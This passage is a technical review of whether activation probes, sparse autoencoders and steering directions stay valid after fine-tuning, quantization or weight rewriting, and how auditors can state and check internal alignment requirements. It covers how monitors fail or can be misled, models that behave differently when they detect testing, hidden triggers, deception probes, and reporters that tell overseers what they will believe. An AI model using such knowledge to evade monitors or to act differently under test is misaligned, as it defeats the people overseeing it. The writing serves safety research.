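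A fine-tuned model starts from its parent's weights, so each coordinate of its residual stream begins with the role it had in the parent. Sweeney tested how much of this survives by pairing the coordinates of parents and descendants by how strongly their activations correlate, then counting the coordinates that matched their own index. The share was 96.2% for Qwen2.5-1.5B and its mathematics version, and 100% for several pairs of base and chat models. The method can also identify a model's parent. A small reasoning model from DeepSeek matched its parent in every coordinate, a sibling of that parent in 91.5%, and a model from the previous Qwen generation in 0.2%.

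Models from separate pretraining runs don't share a training history. Sweeney looked for coordinates that kept the same partner in the other model, and the same sign, across encyclopedia text, mathematics problems and code. Only 28 of 896 coordinates (3.1%) passed for two generations of a small Qwen model, and 10 of 2,048 (0.5%) for two TinyLlama runs. Even matched coordinates can have only loosely similar effects. When Sweeney perturbed both partners in the ten Qwen pairs with opposite signs, the resulting changes in output had a correlation of 0.185, compared with 0.022 for random partners.

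A coordinate's meaning can also change while its index stays the same. Nearly all coordinates kept their indices between Qwen2.5-1.5B and its mathematics version, but an SAE trained on the first model had a normalized reconstruction error of 0.673 (0 is perfect) on the second. Refitting the correspondence between coordinates increased the error.

### Following the saved checkpoints

Saved training checkpoints can help recover how two models' coordinates correspond if nobody has recorded it. Sweeney fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B nine times, relabelled the coordinates at the start of each run, and saved a checkpoint every two steps. After 1,500 steps, matching the final models of two runs directly recovered 60.3% of the coordinates on average. Matching each checkpoint to the next and combining these matches along both runs recovered 91.1%.

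Matching coordinates from one checkpoint to the next helps because a model hardly changes in two steps, so each coordinate still correlates most strongly with itself. By the end of two different runs, the changes have accumulated, and some coordinates correlate more strongly with the wrong coordinate than with the right one. In the Qwen runs, 99.67% of the matches between successive checkpoints contained no errors.

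With this method, errors from one bad match carry through to every later checkpoint. In the worst run of another model, Llama-3.2-1B, two matches six steps apart misplaced 1,901 and 2,017 of the 2,048 coordinates. Almost all the later matches were perfect, but the run ended with only 0.29% of its coordinates correctly identified. Across all the Llama runs, following the checkpoints did slightly worse than direct matching (66.9% against 70.3%). Keeping the original relabelling on file gave 100% for both models without any estimation, because fine-tuning never moved a coordinate to a new position.

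### Frozen probes on updated models

Probes are a harder case than coordinates because they depend on what the activations mean. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) fitted linear probes to two chat models and updated the models in twelve ways. Duan then tested the unchanged probes on 2,520 combinations of model, update, layer, probe and seed. Guessing gives a probe a score of 0.5, and Duan counted a drop of at least 0.05 as large.

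Quantization, which stores the weights with fewer bits, caused large drops in probe scores in 1% to 3% of cases. Fine-tuning with small adapters caused large drops in 43% of cases, and fine-tuning an already quantized model did so in 54%. About one in seven probes on fine-tuned models scored below 0.70, while none did after quantization alone. The results also varied with what the probe detects.

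| Probe detects | Large drops | Median change in score | Median change in detection rate at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe requests among alarming-sounding ones | 8% | −0.005 | −0.03 |
| High-stakes situations | 21% | −0.014 | −0.12 |
| Harmful prompts | 36% | −0.024 | −0.10 |
| Personal information | 57% | −0.089 | −0.07 |

The last column matters most for a deployed monitor, which must keep false alarms rare. A typical probe for harmful prompts lost only 0.024 of its overall score, but the share of harmful prompts it caught at a false-alarm rate of 1% fell by 10 percentage points.

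*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) reports a more reassuring result. Tsatsos trained probes to detect unsafe requests on four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each, a chat model and a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one rotated by 17 to 35 degrees in the successors, but the probes' scores changed by only −0.011 to +0.027.

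The angle is a poor warning sign because a probe can still work after substantial rotation. If the two classes form round clouds of equal size, a 30-degree rotation leaves the probe with cos 30°, or 87%, of their separation. That would lower a score of 0.93 only to about 0.90. The measured losses in the distilled models were even smaller, and the classes were slightly easier to separate in the successors.

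The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Tsatsos used the XSTest prompts, in which safe and unsafe requests contain the same alarming words. Duan's most stable probe used the same prompts and also rarely failed. The position at which a probe reads the activations may matter too. *Represented but misread* (2026) tested probes for the authorship of a text. They transferred between base and post-trained models with little loss when they read the text's own tokens, but less well at the position where the model forms its answer. Duan's probes read the last token of the prompt, whereas Tsatsos averaged over the last eight.

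Even if a probe's score stays stable through further training, a fixed threshold can produce more false positives. At their default threshold, Tsatsos's probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless but alarming prompts from another dataset on the base models, and 38% to 68% on the distilled models.

### Repairing a probe

When a frozen probe fails, the updated model usually still contains the information that the probe once detected. In Duan's tests, new probes trained on the updated models recovered a median of 98% of the lost score. Duan also repaired the old probes without labelled examples, by running both models on the same prompts, fitting a map from the new activations to the old ones, and applying the old probe to the mapped activations. The fitted map is an estimate of the exact conversion that we can use after a rewriting. All 111 cases that needed repair met a lenient criterion of recovering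 half of the lost score, and the probes for personal information and harmful prompts recovered at least 92%.

All four of Duan's probes classify the prompt, and fine-tuning a model doesn't change whether a prompt contains a telephone number. But fine-tuning may make the model more deceptive, and this repair could hide that change from a deception probe by making the new activations resemble the old ones. For such probes, an auditor needs fresh evidence of how the updated model behaves and can't rely on the old activations as the standard.

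### Persona and refusal directions

Directions for behavioural traits last surprisingly long, as measured by whether they can still steer the model after further training. A *persona vector* is the difference between a model's average activations when it expresses a trait, such as malice or flattery, and when it expresses the opposite. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) computed these vectors at 17 points in the pretraining of OLMo-3-7B. They could extract usable vectors after 0.22% of pretraining, and vectors from early checkpoints still steered the finished chat model, although later ones generally had stronger effects.

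The direction itself changed considerably during pretraining. The earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final ones, an angle of more than 70 degrees. Adding an early vector still moves the activations 0.3 times as far along the final direction as adding the final vector would, so an early vector can steer the model if scaled up enough. Successful steering is therefore weak evidence that a direction has stayed the same. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) transferred vectors that improve mathematical reasoning between base, chat and mathematics versions of a model. The transferred vectors typically produced about 0.3 to 0.7 of the gain that a model got from its own vectors.

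*Anchoring Refusal Direction* (Du, Fan and colleagues, 2025) recomputed the refusal direction at intervals while fine-tuning three chat models on ordinary reasoning and dialogue data. The direction drifted in all three, most sharply during the first pass through the data. Some of this apparent drift could be estimation error. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) estimated refusal directions repeatedly from resampled prompts without changing the model. The cosines between estimates were mostly above 0.9 but fell to between 0.7 and 0.8 in some layers of a post-trained Qwen model. A cosine of 0.8 between two checkpoints may therefore reflect real drift in one model and only estimation error in another.

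### Old dictionaries, new activations

Fine-tuning can change a model's SAE feature activations more than its raw activations. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B on four tasks and passed its activations through SAEs trained on the original model. After training on a logical reasoning task, the raw activations at layer 22 had a cosine similarity of 0.960 with the original model's, while the SAE feature activations had a similarity of 0.557.

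Two vectors of equal length with a cosine of 0.96 still differ by 28% of their length. Cosine can also stay high when a small coordinate changes, because large coordinates dominate it. If an activation vector changes from (20, 1) to (20, −1), its cosine with the old vector is 0.995, but a feature that responds only to positive values of the second coordinate switches off.

Whether a sparse autoencoder (SAE) remains usable after further training depends on the model and the training. Tsatsos cites work by Connor Kissane and colleagues in which an SAE trained on the base version of Mistral-7B preserved 98.85% of the chat version's predictive performance, almost as much as an SAE trained on the chat version (99.01%). The same approach worked poorly for an early Gemma model. In *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026), ordinary fine-tuning of a vision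 model made the old SAE's reconstructions worse than guessing the average activation, and about 80% of its concepts no longer matched. Penalizing changes during fine-tuning kept the reconstructions usable, but individual features could still change.

### Separate fine-tunes, similar directions

Fine-tuning a model on different datasets can change its representations in similar ways. Training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as dangerous medical advice, can make a model behave badly on unrelated questions, which is called *emergent misalignment*. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, compared three versions of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct that other researchers had separately fine-tuned on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports. The changes in their activations pointed in nearly the same direction, with a similarity of 0.90,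 compared with 0.11 for random adapters.

The common starting point probably explains much of this. Nadaf had the original model read the same answers twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as reckless and once after one describing the speaker as cautious. The differences in activations between the two readings spanned similar subspaces for four unrelated topics, so the structure existed before the harmful fine-tuning. Tsatsos cites a similar Anthropic finding, in which directions that detect hidden triggers worked in several models built from one base model but not in models with a different base. An auditor therefore has better reason to reuse a direction among models fine-tuned from the same base than across models with different bases.

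A shared direction doesn't establish a shared mechanism, since different attention heads could write the same vector to the residual stream. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) therefore compares the heads involved in three fine-tunes of a smaller Qwen model.

### Using an internal measure during training

A developer can try to keep a target from drifting during further training. Du and colleagues added a term to the training loss that penalizes changes in how far the activations extend along the original refusal direction. Ordinary fine-tuning had raised the success rate of attacks on Llama 2 from 6% to 61%. With a strong penalty early in training, the rate was 20%, and the model did just as well on its new task. For Llama 3, the penalty reduced the rate from 71% to 38%. Du and colleagues mainly compared their method with other safety methods, not with the same penalty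 on a random direction, so some of the benefit may come from keeping the model closer to its starting point.

In *preventative steering*, developers add a vector for an unwanted trait to the model's activations during fine-tuning and remove it afterwards. Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) tested this on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in *Shifting the Gradient*, using training data full of malicious answers. On a scale from 0 to 100, the model's "evil" score was 91.7 after training without the vector and 33.3 after training with it. On milder data, the vector reduced the score from 34.3 to 1.3. A random vector of the same length gave almost no protection, so the choice of direction matters.

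The gradient partly explains the protection. Malicious data normally pushes the activations further along the "evil" direction. Adding the vector during training moves them so far along it that training pushes them back, and the model keeps this correction when the developer removes the vector. When Grant and colleagues removed that part of the gradient, the protection weakened but did not disappear, so something else also contributes. The vector also made the model learn less of a harmless trait. When all the malicious answers were in capital letters, it cut the share of capitals that the model learned to write from 99% to 51%.

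Steering one trait can change others. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) steered three models with vectors for hallucination and sycophancy while fine-tuning them on data that showed those traits. The strongest hallucination steering reduced the success rate of harmful requests on one benchmark from 61% to 22% in Llama-3.1-8B, although the model's hallucination score remained at 94.6%. With sycophancy steering, the success rate in the same model rose from 8.2% to 11.9%. General knowledge and coherence hardly changed, so the usual checks would not have revealed either effect. Each result comes from a single run, which makes the smaller change uncertain.

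Nadaf removed the "reckless speaker" subspace from the activations throughout harmful fine-tuning. Broad misalignment fell from 27.7% of answers to zero, while removing a random subspace of the same size left it at 27.5%. But the model also stopped giving the narrow bad advice in its training data, so the intervention may have prevented it from learning to play a reckless adviser at all. Removing the subspace from the activations of an already fine-tuned model eliminated only about a third of the misalignment. Nadaf also cites an experiment by Drake and Eberstadt in which steering away from such a direction during training raised misalignment from 24% to 51%, though they ran each condition only once. Adding, removing and subtracting a direction during training are different interventions, and success with one is not evidence that another will work.

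Developers can also reward a model for its probe scores, but any measure may stop tracking the intended property once training optimizes for that measure. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, after training against continuously updated deception probes, the reasoning model Qwen3-14B contradicted its stated beliefs less often under pressure. But the models trained for harmlessness rarely refused harmful requests and often answered a harmless reinterpretation instead, in one case giving a recipe for chicken fajitas. A developer who wants clear refusals would have to train and test for them separately.

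## How can an internal alignment requirement be stated and checked?

Anyone who writes a requirement about a model's internal states has to decide which changes to the network should not affect whether the model meets it. These can't include every change that leaves the outputs the same, because the requirement would then depend only on the outputs.

### The argument against full invariance

If a property has the same value in all networks that compute the same function, then the function determines that value, and we don't need to look inside a network to find it. A requirement about such a property is therefore a behavioural requirement, even if an auditor checks it by reading activations.

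A requirement that is more than behavioural must distinguish at least two networks with the same outputs. The two small adding networks we used to test causal abstraction are such a pair. Both return a + b + c, but one has hidden units a + b and c, while the other has a and b + c. The statement "this network computes a + b" is true of the first and false of the second. This remains the case under any invertible linear change of the hidden units, so no such change turns one network into the other.

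Whether the difference between the two adding networks counts depends on the group of rewritings we choose. A symmetry only has to preserve the output for every setting of the weights, so a map that exchanges these two networks and leaves all others alone is a symmetry. All the maps that preserve the output form a symmetry group, and invariance under that group is full invariance. An internal requirement therefore needs a smaller group and a reason for choosing it.

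The standard reorderings, rescalings and rotations each follow a formula that works for every network of a given architecture, so an engineer can apply them without knowing what the network computes. But replacing a network that adds numbers in one order with one that adds them in another requires knowing that the network adds. This is a reason to treat the order of addition as part of how the model works and the orientation of the residual stream as notation.

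An internal difference can matter for alignment even if it has not changed any output observed so far. Nobody has seen all of a model's outputs, and developers will keep changing the model, so the difference could still affect its outputs.

### Internal evidence about untested inputs

A network that computes x + 5·ReLU(x − 1000) seems to copy its input if testers try only values from 0 to 100. Reading its weights would show them a unit that switches on at 1000. Rescaling multiplies the unit's incoming weight and bias by the same factor, so the switching point is 1000 in every rescaled copy. The switching point is a property of the function, so testers could also find it by trying larger inputs, but reading the weights is a better way to find it.

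Santos-Grueiro states the problem in general form. The theorem makes three assumptions:

- Testers see only a finite set of conversations.
- The model's actions may depend on a signal that correlates with being tested.
- Two hypotheses about the model's aims predict the same actions in every tested conversation but different actions elsewhere.

The probability of a tested conversation is a product of the probabilities of the model's actions, averaged over the signal. Each factor is the same under both hypotheses, so each possible test result has the same probability under both, and no scoring rule can distinguish the two hypotheses.

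The proof is short because the third assumption contains most of the conclusion. Finite testing would be enough for the proof even if the model could not detect tests. The signal that reveals a test matters in practice because more tests of the same kind don't help if they all contain it. Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with two simulated agents that cross a grid containing lava. Blue guardrails marked the bridge in every test layout but in only half of the layouts after deployment. The first agent always tried to avoid the lava, and the second took a dangerous short cut when it saw few guardrails. In tests, the first failed in 0.009% of 100,000 runs and the second in 0.008%. After deployment, the first failed in 0.024% and the second in 48.381%.

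A weaker signal allows only a smaller switch. Let I be the mutual information, in nats, between the signal and the setting, which measures how much the signal reveals about whether a test is under way. Santos-Grueiro proves that the probability of any behaviour can differ between tests and deployment by at most √(2I). If I = 0.005, the limit is 0.1. In the lava example, the presence of guardrails carries about 0.22 nats, which gives a limit of 0.66. The second agent's failure rate rose by 0.48, which is within that limit. Making tests look more like real use therefore lowers the limit on how much behaviour can differ between the two.

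Recording internal states can also distinguish two models that act alike in every test, if the probabilities of those states differ between the models in some tests. Such a difference is plausible when one model changes its behavior in response to a cue, because that model has to compute whether the cue is present, even during tests. The second agent, for example, compares the density of guardrails with a threshold in every layout.

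This condition is too easy to meet as stated, because a rotated copy of a safe model is just as safe but has different internal states from the original. The comparison has to use quantities that rotation doesn't change. Even then, a difference shows only that two models work differently, not which one is safe. Santos-Grueiro recommends benchmarks that check whether a model keeps using the intended mechanism as the signs that it is being tested vary, but does not claim that access to internal states solves verification.

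Rare triggers remain hard to check for, because the unit that detects one may stay at zero in every test. An auditor would have to find the detector in the weights or search for inputs that activate it.

### Internal evidence about future training

Two networks that compute the same function can respond differently to the same training, as in the earlier example with weights a = b = 1 and a = 4, b = 1/4. A requirement about behaviour after further training must therefore distinguish between some networks that a requirement about present behaviour can treat as the same.

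| What the requirement concerns | Rewritings it can ignore |
|---|---|
| Present behaviour | All the known symmetries of the architecture |
| Behaviour after further gradient descent | Reorderings, sign flips and rotations, but not rescalings |
| Behaviour after further training with Adam | Reorderings and sign flips |

Each row includes only changes that the architecture allows. Gradient descent treats all directions in weight space alike, so a network and its rewritten copy stay equivalent during training if the rewriting preserves distances between settings of the weights. For rotations of the residual stream, the folded normalization gains must also stay fixed during training. Adam's updates depend on the choice of axes, so most rotations do not preserve equivalence under Adam. For the changes that do, Adam's running averages must be converted along with the weights.

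An auditor may therefore need different groups for different claims about one model. The auditor can ignore the scale of the weights when checking that a probe detects harmful requests in the current model, but has to consider it when checking that fine-tuning on a particular dataset won't remove the model's refusals.

### Four versions of one rule

Take the rule that a model must not assert what it represents as false. Developers could write it in at least four ways:

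- *Fixed vector.* Whenever the model asserts a statement, the inner product of its activations with a published vector must stay below a published threshold. The same numbers apply to every copy.
- *Converted probe.* The threshold applies to the score of a probe, and the rule says how to convert the probe for a rewritten model or refit it for a new one.
- *Causal role.* Some internal variable records whether a statement is false, and setting it to "false" stops the model from asserting the statement.
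- *Relation.* For every input, if an agreed internal reading is "false", the model does not assert the statement.

In the table, D marks results we can derive from the algebra, and M marks measurements. The columns for rescaling and duplicate neurons concern activations inside a feed-forward layer.

| Version | Rotation | Rescaling | Duplicate neurons | Retraining | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
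| Fixed vector | Fails (D, M) | Fails (D) | Can fail (D) | Fails (M) | Sometimes fails (M) |
| Converted probe | Holds (D) | Holds (D) | Holds, but several conversions exist (D) | Needs refitting, which can fail (M) | Refitting usually works (M) |
| Causal role | Holds (D) | Holds if the map may be any linear one (D) | Holds if the swap includes every copy (D) | Needs a new search (M) | The role can change (M) |
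| Relation | Holds if the reading does (D) | Holds if the reading does (D) | Holds if the reading does (D) | The wording carries over, but the reading does not (D) | The result can change (M) |

Sweeney's relabelled models and Duan's fine-tuned ones illustrate why the fixed vector fails. If the layer has a spare neuron, a rewriting can also move a unit's role to a different position.

Duplicate neurons allow more than one way to convert the probe. Suppose a layer has activations (2, 3) and a probe has weights (1, 1), so the score is 5. If we duplicate the first neuron, the activations become (2, 2, 3). The weights (1, 0, 1), (0, 1, 1) and (0.5, 0.5, 1) all give the same score as the original probe on every input, so any of them will do for monitoring. Refitting the probe is less safe because it can change the scores. An L2 penalty is smallest when the weight is split evenly between the two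 copies, and this split halves the penalty on the duplicated neuron. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* describes how extra neurons with no net effect on the output can also bring new features into the layer. A new probe may rely on those features.

The type of probe matters too. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) considers families of probes whose scores are weighted sums of a fixed, finite set of functions. It proves that the only such families that survive every invertible linear change of the activations combined with a shift are polynomials up to a fixed degree, with linear probes as the first case. A family that uses x² and y² but not xy does not survive, because rotating the axes by 45 degrees turns x² into (x + y)²/2, which contains an xy term.

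An auditor running a causal test has to find all the copies of a variable. In the network 2·ReLU(x1) + 3·ReLU(x2), changing the x1 unit's activation from 1 to 5 raises the output by 8. If we first split that unit into two copies with outgoing weights 0.5 and 1.5, making the same change to only the first copy raises the output by 2. An auditor who tested only that copy would conclude that the variable has a quarter of its actual effect. The auditor also has to repeat the test for each training run, because matching components can differ in importance even when the models' outputs are almost identical, as in McCann's bracket models.

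The relation version needs either the converted probe or the causal role to supply the internal reading, so it isn't an alternative to them. Its advantage is that it also includes the output. A rewriting that preserves the reading also preserves the relation, because the output doesn't change either.

### Checking a relation

The relation version is hard to verify because it covers every input. Großmann (2026) collects results on this difficulty in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*. Verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in all cases. For architectures that can run any program, no procedure can always decide whether a system has a given non-trivial alignment property on its whole input domain. These are worst-case results, and Großmann notes that they don't make every restricted system or property hard to verify.

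An auditor can check the requirement on a random sample of inputs. If 3,000 prompts drawn at random from ordinary use produce no violation, the violation rate in ordinary use is below 0.1% with 95% confidence. The sample would probably miss a trigger that occurs once in a million prompts, even if that trigger produced a violation every time.

When violations are rare, a probe's false alarms can also outnumber the real violations it finds. Suppose a model makes 10,000 assertions and represents 10 of them as false. A probe that catches 8 of these and wrongly flags 1% of the others will flag about 108 assertions, of which only 8 are real violations.

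A more basic difficulty is deciding what the model represents. *Represented but misread* tested this with negated statements about geography, such as one saying that a city is *not* in a certain country. The table shows how well each measure separated true statements from false ones in two models, before and after supervised fine-tuning. A score of zero is chance, 4.54 is perfect, and a negative score means the order is reversed.

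| | OLMo 2, before | OLMo 2, after | Apertus, before | Apertus, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on negated statements | 4.54 | 4.54 | 4.54 | 4.54 |
| Probe trained on simple statements | −1.28 | 0.69 | −1.43 | 3.05 |
| The model's own answers | 0.80 | 3.36 | −0.88 | 4.54 |

The first probe worked perfectly throughout, so a requirement about that probe alone would have shown no change. But fine-tuning did change the relation between the probe and the answers, by making the answers agree with the probe. This is the strongest argument for including the output in the requirement.

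Before fine-tuning, the second probe ranked negated statements in the wrong order, apparently because it tracked whether the city and country belong together, regardless of the word "not". The Apertus model's answers showed the same tendency. (Both models answered "False" almost every time before fine-tuning, so the scores reflect how strongly they preferred that answer.) Apertus therefore contradicted what it represented according to the first probe, but largely did not according to the second. The paper did not test whether the answers followed the second probe statement by statement. A relation requirement must specify how to train the probe and include evidence that the probe's reading is the relevant one.

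The location of the change also differed between the models. The study copied activations from the fine-tuned model into the original at one layer and measured how much of the improvement this transferred. Copying activations only at the statement's positions transferred up to 82% in OLMo 2 but at most 23% in Apertus, where the improvement appeared mainly at the positions after the statement. A requirement that specified one layer and position could therefore detect the improvement in one model and miss it in the other.

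### Eliciting latent knowledge

Some requirements have to be relations because nobody knows in advance where the model stores the relevant facts. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) study how to train a model to report what it knows when people can't check the answer. In their example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. Its *predictor* takes a plan and predicts what the vault's camera will show. People approve plans whose predicted videos look good. A plan could fool them by tampering with the camera, but the predictor can predict the fake picture only if it has somehow taken the tampering into account.

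Developers could add a *reporter*, which reads the predictor's internal states and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They would train it on cases where people know the answer. At least two kinds of reporter would answer every training question correctly. A *direct translator* converts the predictor's internal variables into an answer, while a *human simulator* computes what a person would believe after seeing the video.

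| What happens | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in place | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in view of the camera | No | No |
| A thief takes it and fakes the picture perfectly | No | Yes |

Only the last row separates them, and training can't include it, because people would label it wrongly.

The target is the relation between what the predictor has computed and what the reporter answers. This relation doesn't have to correspond to a place in the network. For example, a predictor might represent what is at each point in space and have no variable for "the diamond is in the room". The reporter would then have to combine many variables to translate the predictor's computation into an answer, and the right combination might differ between predictors.

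Because the two reporters give the same answers in training, Christiano and colleagues look for penalties that depend on how a reporter works. One penalizes complexity, since a simulator needs a whole model of human reasoning. But translation could be more complex than simulation if the predictor is large enough and uses sufficiently unfamiliar concepts. Another penalizes reporters that use the predictor's late computations, since a simulator needs the finished video. Their counterexample to this second penalty is a thief who acts only if nobody can notice. The predictor may compute that people won't notice a theft before it computes whether the theft happens, so a reporter that uses only early computations could still report what people will believe.

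Christiano and colleagues suggest a third penalty, on reporters that work with many predictors. A translator depends on details of one predictor, such as its coordinates. For instance, it might check whether variables 38 and 187 are equal, which would be meaningless in another network. A simulator needs only the video, so it works with any predictor that produces one.

If an auditor rewrites the predictor but leaves the reporter unchanged, the translator's answers turn into nonsense, while the simulator's stay the same. A rewriting test that rewards stable answers without converting the reporter would therefore select the simulator, which is the dishonest one. Requiring full invariance has the same flaw, because a reporter that depends only on the predictor's inputs and outputs can't reveal anything that the video hides. The auditor has to convert the part of the reporter that reads the internal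 states, just as a rewriting of the residual stream converts every matrix that reads from it.

The penalty can also fail, because a simulator could check whether it is attached to the predictor it was trained with and give nonsense answers if it isn't. It would then work with only one predictor, as a translator does. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a later proposal that rewards reporters whose answers are sensitive to the predictor's internal state. A simulator can satisfy it by using that state as a source of random numbers to choose among the situations that fit the video. A reporter can therefore depend on the predictor's internal state without translating it.

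Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) state the problem as a theorem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They call an answer truthful if it is correct, and honest if it gives the value the system considers most probable. Their main result assumes an evaluator that makes no mistakes during training but would make some in other situations. An honest system and one that predicts the evaluator's verdict then receive the same feedback, so a training method that does not favor one over the other when they perform equally well may produce either. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the system can learn to predict, every fully capable system will predict the verdict instead of answering honestly.

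The theorem shows that the bad outcome is possible, not that it is likely. It assumes that people and the system describe the world with the same variables, which removes the translation problem that most worried Christiano and colleagues, so the impossibility arises even in an easier version of the problem. The theorem doesn't cover methods that favor some systems because of their internals, and Friedl and colleagues suggest using interpretability to provide feedback.

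*Split Personality Training* (2026) cites work on "quirky" models in which linear probes recovered correct answers from the activations when the models' outputs were wrong. Instead of an external decoder, its method trains a second persona inside the model that has access to the model's internal states. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) tells the model during training how reliable its evaluator is, in the hope that the model will generalize to an ideal evaluator. Friedl and colleagues' result implies that this generalization is not guaranteed if training uses only feedback on answers.

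### An audit in six steps

Kim's test of gradient rankings and Karasan's test of component counts can serve as models for a general audit.

1. *Name the group, the measure and the decision.* The group depends on the architecture. For example, LayerNorm allows fewer rotations than RMSNorm. The auditor should also fix the data, the threshold and the rule for converting the measure before seeing any results.
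2. *Rewrite the model.* The copies should include mild and extreme rescalings, several rotations and, if the architecture has room, split or spare neurons. Random rotations alone would never reveal a dependence on scale.
3. *Confirm equal outputs.* Kim records the largest difference in any output score and the share of predictions that change. If the outputs differ by more than rounding error, the audit is invalid, because the auditor can't attribute later differences to the coordinates.
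4. *Recompute the measure and the decision.* A tiny change can flip a decision near the threshold, while a large one may flip nothing. The auditor should also rerun the procedure on the original model with new random numbers. Without this control, ordinary noise could look like dependence on coordinates.
5. *Repeat across seeds and checkpoints.* The models now differ in more than coordinates, so a change in the measure may be correct. The auditor has to compare it with behaviour, and report results for both the unchanged probe and a refitted one.
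6. *Report the range.* An average can hide a single copy in which the decision is reversed.

The two-unit network 2·ReLU(x1) + 3·ReLU(x2) shows what steps 1–4 and 6 produce. The input is (1, 1), and an alarm goes off if the measure exceeds 1.5.

| Copy | Output | Activation of the first x1 unit | Contribution of that unit | Contribution of all x1 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
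| x1 unit scaled by 10 | 5 | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| x1 unit split in two | 5 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Range | 5 | 1 to 10 | 0.5 to 2 | 2 |
| Alarm | | In one copy | In two copies | In all three |

An audit that tested only rescaling would have accepted the single unit's contribution as invariant. Splitting the unit divides that contribution among the copies, so the auditor has to add up the contributions of all units with the same incoming direction.

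The range measured across a handful of copies is only a lower limit on the true range. Sometimes algebra gives the full answer, as when Kim's formula shows that a head's gradient score has no maximum, which no finite number of copies could establish. In other cases algebra shows less than the experiment does. Karasan derives a lower bound on how much the component count must vary over all allowed rotations, but the bound is above zero for only 15.2% of the passages, while nearly all the counts changed in the experiment.

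The fifth step needs checkpoints that have actually changed. Tsatsos left out models trained only with reinforcement learning because their activations had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9998 with those of the base model, so almost any probe would have passed. Control directions also help. In the distilled models, the direction for unsafe requests rotated about as much as 38 directions that Tsatsos built from labels unrelated to safety. Without these controls, a rotation of 30 degrees might have looked like a specific loss of safety.

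The auditor also needs to know whether the developer trained against the measure. If the developer used a fixed probe as a training signal, that probe's score is poor evidence in a later audit, as *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* showed. In that case, the auditor should fit a new probe on data that the developer did not use.

### What a passed audit leaves open

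A measure can pass every step and still detect the wrong thing. For example, a probe that mostly detects alarming words would give the same result in every rewritten copy, and could survive retraining because the words don't change. Tsatsos compared the probes with a classifier given only the text of each request. The probes scored 0.15 to 0.20 higher on the XSTest prompts, whose safe and unsafe requests share the same alarming words, but as little as 0.03 higher on a second set of prompts for one model family.

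Passing the audit rules out one explanation for a result, namely that it comes from the tested choices of coordinates. This holds only for the rewritings in the named group. Passing does not show that the rule holds for prompts outside the sample, or that the model uses what the probe detects, which would take an intervention to show. Evidence that the result concerns honesty has to come from elsewhere.
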